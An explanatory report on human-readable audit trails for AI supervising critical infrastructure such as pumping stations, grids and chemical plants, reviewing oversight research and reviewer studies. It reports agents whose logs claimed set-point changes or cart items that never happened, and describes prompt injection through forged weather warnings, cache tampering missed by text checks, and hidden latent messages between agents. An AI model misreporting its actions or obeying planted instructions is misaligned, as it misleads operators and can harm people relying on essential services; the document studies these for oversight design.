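# Human-readable audit trails in the assurance of AI that controls critical infrastructure

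## How AI enters infrastructure control, and what a readable record is

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose failure would deprive people of essential services, such as electricity, water, transport, communications and payments. Computers have controlled much of it for decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now entering the same control systems. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe AI as becoming essential to energy grids, transport and communications, and expect people to have fewer opportunities to intervene in real time.

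An audit trail is a stored, ordered record of what a system received, decided and did, and of who or what authorised its actions. One proposed safeguard would let AI act on infrastructure only through logged exchanges that people can read. The alternative is to rely only on machine-to-machine interfaces, where software exchanges coded commands, data or internal model states without text meant for people. Whether the safeguard improves oversight depends partly on where the AI sits in a control system and how fast that part of the system works.

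### The layers of a control system

Operational technology (OT) consists of computers and devices that, unlike office information technology, monitor or change physical processes. Its basic unit is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the loop's three parts. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a pump or a valve. An AI system that changes the set point therefore controls the process indirectly, because the controller still operates the pump.

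Engineers use the Purdue model to sort this equipment into levels. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other bodies, lists typical AI uses at each level.

| Level | Equipment | Usual time scale | AI uses listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves, breakers | Milliseconds to minutes, as part of a loop | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
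| 1, local controllers | Programmable controllers, remote terminal units | Fractions of a second | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2, local supervision | Operators' screens and supervisory control software (SCADA) | Seconds to minutes | Predictive models that warn operators of equipment faults |
| 3, site systems | Data archives, production management | Seconds to days | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
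| 4 and 5, business network | Planning, accounts, company-wide analysis | Days to months | Language models and AI agents, often working on exported data |

The time scales come from NIST and from OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a summary of an industrial standard with similar levels. NIST gives loop cycles of milliseconds to minutes, and describes a control centre that collects readings from its field sites at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. *ISA-95* gives the figures for local controllers, site systems and business planning. Level numbers differ between documents. The OPC Foundation counts sensors as Level 1 and SCADA as Level 3, while the trade magazine Control Global and CISA place SCADA at Level 2.

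CISA places predictive machine learning at Levels 0 to 3 and large language models, which generate text in response to text, mostly on the business network. Researchers have since tested language models at the supervisory layer in simulation. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) used a language model to set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a drainage network in eastern China in which language-model agents ran seven pumps at two stations. The agents read official weather warnings and started pumping before the rain came. Over ten storms, they cut flood and overflow volumes by 69 to 91 per cent compared with the existing water-level rules.

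In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change set points on a real industrial air-drying system at a Korean research institute. The agents brought the temperature or humidity into its target band in 12 of 14 runs.

A language model fits this layer because, as Rosenthal notes, an interval of five to fifteen minutes gives the model time to compute. The length of the interval also determines whether a person can read anything before it takes effect. NIST warns that people may be unable to reliably meet the timing needs of fast processes, and no operator (the person on shift who watches and controls the process) could keep up with reading the output of a controller that responds in a fraction of a second.

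### Advice, approval and acting alone

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways for people and AI to share control of power grids, railways and air traffic: full human control with AI assistance, joint decision-making, and full AI control. Joint decision-making includes both a person and an AI system working in parallel, each free to act, and an AI system whose specific proposals a person accepts, rejects or modifies. Who releases each action matters more for an audit trail than which of these modes applies. On that basis, AI either advises, acts after a person's approval, or acts alone.

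Advisory AI informs operators but does not act on the process itself. GridOptions, a control-room tool at a company that runs a transmission grid, offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines within the next 24 hours, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The operators choose a plan and carry it out. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as one of the first tools of its kind in a field that is still at an early stage. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) reports on another advisory system, which answers operators' questions about the control logic at two gas-fired power plants.

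AI that acts after approval prepares a command and waits for a person to release it. How well this works depends heavily on how many commands the person must review. At Rosenthal's five-minute interval, a single AI supervisor produces 96 proposals in an eight-hour shift, and an operator may watch many stations.

AI that acts alone usually works within limits. In Joo and Kim's plant, every command passed through fixed software that could refuse it. Tian and colleagues' system falls back on the older water-level rules when a command fails its checks. *OperAItor* (2026), a design for chemical plants, restricts its agent to a fixed list of supervisory commands and bars it from changing protection thresholds or bypassing the plant's safety system. That safety system is a form of independent protection, a separate device or rule that forces the process to a safe state whatever the AI does. Recording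 a command as "approved" when software only found no violation would mislead readers, because no person has looked at the command.

### Four kinds of record

A readable record is a logged entry that a trained operator or auditor can understand without software to decode it. People often use the term for four things without distinguishing between them, though they differ in who or what writes them.

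An event log lists events such as readings, alarms, commands and logins in chronological order. Control rooms kept such logs long before AI, but the logs can now also serve as input to AI. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system in which agents subscribe to the parts of a time-ordered event log that concern their role and issue commands based on what they receive. An error in such a log can therefore lead an agent to issue a wrong command to the plant, as well as mislead an investigator.

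A decision record covers one choice: the inputs, the options, the action chosen and the approval. In Rosenthal's design, for example, software simulates the column 30 minutes ahead before each change of target and tests the result against nine safety constraints. If any constraint fails, the software blocks the proposal and logs which one failed, the margin on all nine, the rejected targets and the targets it used instead. Refusals should be recorded as carefully as changes. In Joo and Kim's runs, the checking software refused 25 of the 61 commands it received, and a log of only completed changes would have omitted all 25.

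The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes while working towards an answer or action. It is longer and looser than the short rationale that a model may attach to a decision. The company that runs the plant may not control whether a trace exists. Rosenthal used a setting to request that the trace be switched off, but the company hosting the model ignored the setting, and the responses still included one.

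Finally, software agents send messages to one another. In Tian and colleagues' system, one agent turns weather warnings into a structured forecast and sends it to the agent that runs the pumps. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a validation agent responds to a bad proposal with a structured report of the limits it would break, and another agent uses that report to rewrite the request. Such messages can show why a proposal changed between its first draft and final version, which the final version's decision record may leave out.

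### One change at a pumping station, written twice

Take an invented pumping station where an AI supervisor may propose a new set point for the wet well, the tank in which water collects before the pumps lift it. Heavy rain is on its way. The supervisor wants to lower the target level from 2.40 to 1.80 metres so that the tank has room. The station's controller uses Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that a great many industrial devices still accept. Under Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006), the whole instruction takes five bytes, here in hexadecimal (base 16) notation:

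`06 00 28 00 B4`

The code 06 is the command to write one register, a numbered slot in the controller's memory. The next two bytes give the address, 40 in decimal, which is register 41 because the protocol counts from zero. The last two give the new value, 180. In this station, register 41 holds the target level in centimetres. The controller writes the value and returns the same five bytes as confirmation.

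The same change as a readable entry might run as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of change | 14 November 2026, 02:10:04 |
| Change | Station 7, wet-well level set point, from 2.40 m to 1.80 m |
| Author | AI supervisor, version 3.2, under its own account |
| Inputs | Level 2.31 m; both pumps available; official warning of heavy rain from 04:00 |
| Options | Keep 2.40 m; lower to 2.10 m; lower to 1.80 m |
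| Reason | Free storage in the tank before the rain arrives |
| Limits checked | Range 1.20 to 3.00 m: within. Step 0.60 m of 0.80 m allowed. Total change in 24 hours 0.60 m of 1.00 m allowed. Last change 31 hours ago, minimum wait 30 minutes |
| Approval | Proposed 02:07:10; operator with badge 118 approved 02:09:41 |
| Result | Controller read back 1.80 m at 02:10:05 |

The list of limits is based on the checks in Joo and Kim's plant, where the software also tests whether the set point is on the permitted list and whether a person has recently made a change.

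The coded message shows that the controller was instructed to put 180 in register 41, and the reply shows that it did so. A person needs the station's register map to learn that 180 is a water level in centimetres. Modbus Organization's *An Introduction to Modbus* explains that such maps normally come from the manufacturer's documentation. One version of Modbus allows the codes to be sent as text characters, which a technician can view on a plain terminal, but the numbers still need the map to interpret them. The message also omits the old value, although an earlier message in the log may supply it.

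The message also does not identify its sender. According to CISA guidance from February 2026, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, many owners still use protocols without basic authentication, so an attacker can impersonate a device or alter a message in transit. A log entry showing that the command came from the AI supervisor's network address is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor sent it.

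The readable entry answers these questions at a glance, but its fields come from different sources. The software that handled the command can fill in the time, the limits, the approval and the value read back, while the reason comes from the model. If the model also supplied the other fields, the entry could describe events that never happened. In one of Joo and Kim's runs, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes, but during that time its responses reported five set-point changes, four of them with read-back values. The checking software's log showed that nothing had changed.

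### Three designs

An AI supervisor can send its commands as readable text. It would send a line such as "Station 7: lower wet-well set point to 1.80 m", and interpreting software would turn it into the five bytes. Every action would then have a readable entry, provided the AI had no other route to the controller. But the controller still accepts only codes, so a faulty interpreter could turn a correct sentence into a wrong command. Rosenthal's supervisor works partly this way. The model returns a short structured text with two named targets and a rationale, but the software acts only on the two numbers, so a mistaken rationale would not change the column's behaviour.

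In another design, the AI sends coded commands and the system translates them into readable entries. The value of an entry then depends on what translates it. A fixed template that combines the command, the register map and the results of the checks gives the same entry for the same command every time. A language model could write a fuller account, but it could also add details that weren't in the source data. Fu and Gabriel divided the work in a similar way at their power plants, where fixed software retrieves the technical evidence and the language model interprets requests and explains results. When they replaced a model that planned its own searches with fixed search plans, repeated runs on 40 test questions retrieved identical evidence, and the median response was three times faster.

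The remaining design keeps only coded commands and raw logs. The log records the bytes with times and network addresses, so the system can't introduce a translation error when it writes the log. The reader must later decode the bytes using the register map that was valid at the time. The reason for a command, the options and the approval are lost unless another system kept them.

### What a record is for

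Someone may read a record to stop a bad action, find faults in routine review, or reconstruct events afterwards. An entry that works well for one of these purposes can be inadequate for another.

To stop an action, a person must see the proposal before it takes effect and have the time and authority to refuse it. The operator in the example had two and a half minutes. An entry that appears only after the command cannot prevent it. That is too late when the command opens a circuit breaker, which takes effect almost at once, but a slow process may still allow a correction. In Joo and Kim's plant, the room temperature took hours to follow a change of set point, so an operator who read the log twenty minutes late could have reversed most of the effect.

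Routine review looks for patterns across many entries. An AI supervisor that decides every five minutes makes 2,016 decisions a week at a single station, so reviewers have to sample, search or count. In Joo and Kim's log, 15 of the 25 refusals named a set point that the agents had no permission to change. In 11 of those 15, it was the chilled-water set point, which the plant's own written knowledge advises adjusting together with another. Counting the refusals shows that the agents were following guidance people had given them, which would not have been clear from any single refusal.

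An investigator reconstructing a failure, perhaps months later, wants the complete sequence: the warning the supervisor received, the proposals it dropped, the approval, the bytes that reached the controller and the level the tank reached. The investigator can test some of this as well as read it. For example, they can reproduce each verdict of Rosenthal's safety check from the column simulation, the list of constraints and a stated numerical tolerance. The language model's choice is harder to repeat because, as Rosenthal points out, a company that serves a closed model can update it silently between calls. An entry that lists "AI supervisor" without a version may not identify which model made the decision.

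## The reasoning for and against making AI communicate in readable form

A readability rule could require a readable record of each action, which a fixed template can produce from coded commands. It could also require the AI itself to communicate in text. Writing text takes time and computing power, so anyone arguing for this stricter rule has to show what it adds beyond a good record.

### The case for readable channels

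The most familiar argument is that AI in control of essential services should communicate in a form outsiders understand, so that they can check its commands. A fault can go unnoticed unless someone outside the system examines the command, and people can examine only what they understand. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists readability by bystanders among the benefits of a shared language. It cites a 2025 demonstration in which two AI agents switched to a sound-based protocol after detecting that they were dealing with a machine.

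The argument for making AI communicate in readable form does not fully hold for coded commands, because a register map already makes them readable, in the same way every time. No such map exists for the internal states of a language model, so the argument is much stronger for messages between AI models than for commands to a controller.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier research: causal power over the system, epistemic access (knowing what the system is doing), self-control and fitting intentions. Readable messages improve only epistemic access.

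Another argument for readable communication is that operators can refuse a bad action only if they can compare it with what they know about the plant's levels, flows, voltages and named equipment. An AI system that must state its decisions in those terms has to specify a definite action, such as lowering the level at Station 7 from 2.40 to 1.80 metres. Software that checks limits needs the same named quantity and number.

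Making an AI communicate in readable form works where the statement controls the action. In Rosenthal's distillation column, the two targets do this, so an operator who reads them is reading the actual command. The accompanying rationale is not tied to the action in this way, and only tests can show whether such reasons are true.

The last argument for text is that evidence should remain usable after the supplier is gone. An owner may need a record years after the company that made the AI has withdrawn the model or closed. People can still read text then, but they may be unable to interpret a stored internal state without the model that produced it. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen works on passing internal states between models, explains that one model often cannot use another's states directly, and that even states of the same size and shape may encode incompatible features.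 To reproduce a result, researchers need details such as the exact model version, the layer that supplied the state and the numerical precision.

Coded commands remain readable longer, because anyone with the published Modbus specification and the station's register map can still decode them. Text preserves what the model wrote, but an investigator without the model cannot rerun the decision to check whether the result would be the same.

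### Messages made of numbers

A language model works internally with long lists of numbers. To write, it converts them step by step into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model that reads the text converts the tokens back into numbers. Latent communication skips both conversions by passing the sender's internal numbers directly to the receiver. These may be embeddings, which represent individual tokens; hidden states, which are the outputs of the model's layers; or a key-value cache, which holds the numbers that let a model refer back to everything it has read.

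Liu estimates that a hidden state has 1,000 to 10,000 times the raw capacity of a text token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of *V* tokens conveys at most log₂ *V* bits, or about 15 to 17. A hidden state typically consists of at least 4,096 numbers of 32 bits each, and Liu puts its raw capacity at more than 40,000 bits. The extra capacity can hold the alternatives and the probability the model assigned to each, which are lost when the model outputs a single token.

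The estimate compares one state with one token, but messages have many tokens. A text of 200 tokens could carry up to about 3,000 bits, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 13. Capacity is also only an upper limit, and Liu warns that a richer message is not necessarily more useful. A final command needs very little capacity. At the invented pumping station, the permitted range of 1.20 to 3.00 metres contains 181 whole-centimetre settings, so fewer than 8 bits are enough to pick one. Any benefit from latent messages would have to come from the agents' work before the command.

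Liu concedes that text has one decisive advantage because people can read it immediately. Latent messages need extra tools to interpret, so Liu prefers text when people must review an exchange or when it crosses between organisations. For systems under strict audit, Liu suggests sending a short visible statement with the latent message and binding the two cryptographically. This would prove which message accompanied which statement, but not that the two mean the same thing, which Liu leaves for future tests.

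### Whether receivers use the content

Large capacity does not show that a receiving model uses what it receives. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this by replacing messages just before they entered the receiver and keeping everything else the same. The receiver got one of four things:

- the sender's message about the current question;
- the sender's message about a different question from the same test;
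- a message that the receiver had generated itself, with the same amount of computation;
- no message.

The audit used five measures. One tested whether the message contained information about the sender, in this case whether the sender's own answer was correct. Two measured how much the receiver's predictions changed, one when a message was present and the other when a message about another question replaced the original. The last two measured how much accuracy depended on content about the current question and how much accuracy a separate sender added beyond what the receiver could generate for itself.

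Zhang and Emu ran the audit on the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. They used three tests, GSM8K (school arithmetic), ARC-C (multiple-choice science) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no message.

| Test and model | Total change | Change with a message about another question | Added by content about the current question |
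|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-C, 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-C, 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, receiving any message of this kind lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and relevant content recovered about 5 of them, so the message seemed to make almost no difference overall. On MATH-500, more than half of the smaller model's gain remained when the message was about a different problem.

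The samples were small (40 to 100 questions per row), and several of the estimates are compatible with no effect. The clearest evidence that content mattered comes from the smaller model on GSM8K and MATH-500. Still, the results cast doubt on using a translation tool to make latent messages auditable, because even a perfect translation would give an auditor only the content, which may account for only part of a message's effect on the receiver. The audit covered only latent messages, so it does not show whether receivers use text any more faithfully.

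*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) later provided causal evidence that training can make such channels carry content in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it token by token. The channels relied on components trained for each task, and initial attempts to reuse them on different tasks brought no detectable benefit. According to the paper, latent messages may also contain sensitive information even though people cannot read them. An owner who accepts an unreadable channel therefore can't count on it to keep plant data confidential.

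### Delay, ambiguity and planted instructions

Some control actions are useful only if they arrive in time, and models take time to write and read text. A text requirement could therefore make control worse. Liu reports that one method based on hidden states cut delay by a factor of up to 24 on long tasks. The survey also gives the condition under which a latent message saves time:

*t*(saved) > *t*(setup) + *S*/*B* + *t*(align) + *t*(inject)

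AI models can exchange latent messages, such as a key-value cache, instead of text. This is faster only if the time saved by not writing and rereading text exceeds the time needed to set up the transfer, send the message, adapt it to the receiver and insert it. The sending time depends on the size of the message and the capacity of the link. Over a link of 100 megabits a second between two pumping stations, for example, a key-value cache of 500 megabytes would take 40 seconds to send, while a 150-word message of about one kilobyte would take less than a millisecond. Latent messages save the most time when both models run on the same machine or a fast local network.

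The objection that readable messages cause delay is weakest at the supervisory level, where language models are most likely to be used for control. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters in a supervisory system that acts every five minutes. It would matter in a fast local controller, but few people propose that the small models suited to that level should communicate in text.

Ambiguity is a more practical problem. Commands should not be in ordinary language if a receiver could misread them and cause damage. Liu gives phrases such as "the previous step" as examples of references that a receiver has to reconstruct. In a plant, "Lower the north tank a little" would be just as ambiguous. Designers can avoid most of this ambiguity by giving each message fixed fields for the equipment, the quantity, the old and new values and the unit. Operators can still read these messages, though they look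 more like forms than conversation.

Text also gives outsiders a way to plant instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, and may treat a sentence in the data as an instruction. In a system like Tian and colleagues' drainage network, the agents read official weather warnings. An attacker who could forge a warning might add a line telling the agents to leave two pumps off for maintenance.

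This objection applies to text that a model reads. A model that reads no outside text can still write readable proposals for fixed software to carry out, so a readability rule need not create the weakness. When agents must read outside text, software can first reduce it to fixed fields, and fixed limits on commands still apply if an attack succeeds.

Latent channels don't remove the danger either. Liu cites experiments in which checks on the visible text missed tampering with the cache. Integrity checks on the transmitted data caught the tampering, but they cannot catch harmful content from a sender with valid credentials. An altered cache can affect later decisions without leaving a readable trace, unlike a planted sentence, which an investigator can at least find in a text log.

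### How much an operator could read

Readable entries can pile up quickly on a power grid, because supply and demand must stay balanced from moment to moment or the grid's frequency drifts from its normal value. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, compares frequency to the water level in a tank. Automatic generation control works like a valve that keeps adjusting the flow to hold that level.

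Some grid companies send generators a new control signal every 4 seconds, or 21,600 a day. If each signal had a readable entry of 30 words, a day's entries would total 648,000 words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) estimates from 190 studies that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At that rate, a person would need about 45 hours to read one day's entries.

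| Source of entries | Entries a day | Words each | Reading time for one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid control signal, every 4 seconds | 21,600 | 30 | 45 hours |
| AI supervisor, every 5 minutes | 288 | 150 | 3 hours |
| The same supervisor, short entries | 288 | 30 | 36 minutes |
| AI supervisor, every 15 minutes | 96 | 150 | 1 hour |
| Forty supervisory decisions | 40 | 150 | 25 minutes |

These times allow for reading alone. Comparing an entry with the state of the plant and deciding whether to refuse it would take longer.

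A supervisor that acts every five minutes makes 12 proposals an hour. At 150 words each, they take seven and a half minutes to read, so an operator with eight such stations would spend the whole shift reading. Experience with alarms suggests that the practical limit is lower. According to Emerson, a supplier of control systems, three widely used alarm guides put the most an operator can manage over the long term at an average of 12 new alarms an hour. A single five-minute supervisor makes that many proposals, and although many are more routine than an alarm, the operator still has to make a decision on each one.

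Alarm rates even slightly over the limit may be too high. HPOG, which publishes guidance on human performance in the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Investigators found that the operators routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day, or about 13 to 17 an hour.

A rule that a person must read every action before it takes effect could cover only slow supervisory decisions, site-level recommendations and the business network. Even there, each operator could handle only a few stations unless the AI rarely proposed changes. For local controllers and automatic grid control, a rule could instead require readable log entries for things that rarely change, such as limits, model versions and switches between advising and acting automatically.

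Routine review can rely on samples, which can reveal a lasting fault but are nearly useless for finding a brief one. A reviewer who reads one in 1,000 grid signals, chosen at random, has about 22 entries a day, which take less than three minutes to read. The chance of catching a fault that affects *k* signals is 1 − 0.999^*k*. This is 0.1 per cent for a fault in a single signal, and it reaches 50 per cent only after about 46 minutes of continuous faulty signals.

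The length of the record matters least to investigators, because they can choose which part to read. One hour of grid signals comes to 27,000 words, which take just under two hours to read.

Owners could also have software read everything and pass suspicious entries to a person. Text is useful even when people don't read most of it, because a monitoring model from a different supplier can. Most latent methods, by contrast, require the sender and receiver to have the same or similar internal structure. A monitoring model that reads text is vulnerable to planted instructions, so its inputs need the same protection as those of the AI it monitors.

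### False comfort

Critics of human-oversight duties argue that such rules can do harm by leading regulators and the public to accept a system they would otherwise refuse. This can happen when people cannot reliably catch faults but the rule lets an owner claim that someone is watching. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies on the use of algorithms in government decisions and argued that people cannot do the checking the policies expect of them. According to Green, the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms, create a false sense of security, and allow suppliers and agencies to avoid blame.

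Green proposes institutional oversight instead, in which an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned human checks work, and then submit both to public review. The policies Green criticised remain popular. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector AI policy.

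*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the phrase "human in the loop", comparing it to greenwashing, the use of misleading environmental claims. It also points to a legal incentive. Some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding even a nominal human role can remove those protections.

The same paper accepts that the phrase "in the loop" can be accurate in physical control, because a person can occupy a real place in a control loop. By this test, an operator is in the loop if they must release a set point before it reaches the controller. An operator who receives a log entry afterwards is only being kept informed, even though the readable text may be the same in both cases.

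In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI makes people worse at it over time. Constant requests for approval lead people to stop paying close attention. They also get less practice at the underlying task, which leaves them less able to take over when the AI fails. If developers then train the AI on those approvals, it may learn to write plans that are easy to skim and approve.

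Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that better explanations and richer audit logs would solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary but think them insufficient, because reading a log takes the same attention and skill that heavy use of AI erodes. Logs also don't shorten long shifts or supply expertise that reviewers lack. This is a position paper, and much of its recent evidence comes from programmers and chatbot users. It remains uncertain how strongly heavy use of AI erodes attention and skill in control rooms, where operators work in shifts and can train on simulators.

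Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the fullest reply in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They agree that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and they propose designing it in layers. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs, those in the systemic layer look for patterns and change the system, and those in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. Someone who cannot stop a fast action might still find the fault behind it by reviewing a week's records.

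Gaube and colleagues also set out what each layer of oversight needs. The relevant information must be available, and overseers must notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to act while action is still feasible. The group tried its planning template on four cases, including air traffic control. In a hiring case, the template revealed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The template can therefore expose gaps in a plan, but the group did not measure whether it reduced harm. The group also accepts that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need built-in restrictions before use.

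*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes replacing claims about a human in the loop with explicit tests of reviewing power. For example, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the AI's output to see whether reviewers catch them. At the pumping station, the owner could insert a proposal to raise the tank level just before a storm, with software set to block the command if the operator approved it. An owner who never runs such a test has little basis for claiming the approval step protects anyone.

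The critique therefore applies strongly to rules that treat a readable log as proof of oversight, but much less to keeping readable records for investigators, who can do their work even if nobody was alert at the time.

### What the arguments predict

Several of these arguments can be right at once. For example, readable entries might help a reviewer who has ten to read but not one who has a thousand. Each argument still implies a prediction that evidence could contradict.

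| Argument | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check | Independent reviewers find more faults with readable records than with coded logs and a decoder | They find the same faults in the same time |
| Familiar terms | Operators refuse more bad proposals when each names the equipment and the old and new values | Refusals of good proposals rise just as much |
| Evidence outlasts the supplier | Investigators can settle the cause of an old failure from text alone | They need the original model or its maker |
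| Delay | Control gets worse when supervisory agents must write text | Results match those of agents with a faster channel |
| Ambiguity | Free text leads to more wrong commands than fixed fields | Error rates are equal |
| Volume | Reviewers miss a larger share of faults as entries per hour increase | Detection holds steady at high volumes |
| Planted instructions | Agents that read outside text issue more harmful commands under attack than agents limited to fixed fields | Both resist equally well |
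| False comfort | Owners with readable logs relax other protections without catching more faults | They keep those protections and catch more faults |

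## Experiments on people who check an AI system's records

Researchers have tested a few of these predictions on people, mostly with AI agents that browse the web or write code and rarely in control rooms. Much of the work concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Older experiments gave reason for caution. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, as an operator does when approving a command. Most of those experiments predate AI agents, which take many steps towards a goal and leave a readable record of them.

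### Errors in the record of a finished task

Magentic-UI is an agent that operates a web browser for its user. Its interface shows the plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this display and several alternatives in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

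Participants first gave the agent three tasks at once, and could edit its plan or take over the browser. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 price comparisons. The price comparison involved working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six runs the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

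In the one wrong pizza order, the participant had added side dishes, and the log listed three items as placed in the cart. The participant read and believed the entry, although the cart in the browser contained only two. Joo and Kim's agent similarly reported set-point changes that never happened. Both errors could be found only by comparing the log with a second source, so reading the log more carefully would not have helped.

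Grunde-McLaughlin's group then tried three shorter summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a cited summary linked each statement to a screenshot, and a specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the cited summary and 65 per cent with the specification. They took nearly nine minutes per answer with the specification, compared with six and a half with the others. The group tested each summary on a different set of tasks, which may explain some of the differences.

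Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can still contain a badly executed step, and a flowchart draws attention to the plan. At the invented pumping station, "free storage in the tank before the rain arrives" would still be a sensible reason even if the tank-level reading it relied on were an hour old.

For the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log, linking each requirement and assumption to the step that supported it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

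| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, all answers (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when participants missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers. With so few wrong answers, the study was likely to detect only a very large improvement in the share caught, from 54 per cent to about 90 per cent. The results for time and confidence are also uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval for the time saved in catching errors includes zero and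 the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it.

The new display put a green tick beside each requirement recorded as met in the agent's log, even when the log was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. Control-room designers could easily make the same mistake. A tick beside a set-point change would be more reliable if it were based on the value read back from the controller.

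Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday work.

### What people do when they check

A person can check a lot and still miss the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and contained a silent defect that passed the checks in the other two. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

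Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers used prompts, test runs and edits to trace where each attempt succeeded or failed.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
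| Tested a relevant requirement, but not one that could expose the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Recognised and fixed the defect after a targeted test | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The participant had to think of that test before the log could contain evidence of the error.

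Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Checking a set point should take less time than checking code, but an operator who spent 10.8 minutes on each proposal could check only about 5.6 an hour, less than half of the 12 produced by an AI supervisor that makes one every five minutes.

Participants spent 62 per cent of the time without typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43 per cent on tasks where they missed it. Approval software could easily misclassify this time as inattention. The researchers could not distinguish the two groups of tasks by pulse or breathing, or by eye movements once they compared each person with themselves. An owner would therefore learn little about whether operators are checking properly by counting their clicks or tracking their gaze.

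After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They were no more likely than before to go beyond the automatic checks, but they chose more relevant tests and interpreted the results better. Practice could explain part of the gain, but feedback may also have helped. The result gives some support to planting known errors in an AI system's proposals, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, provided that operators find out which ones they missed.

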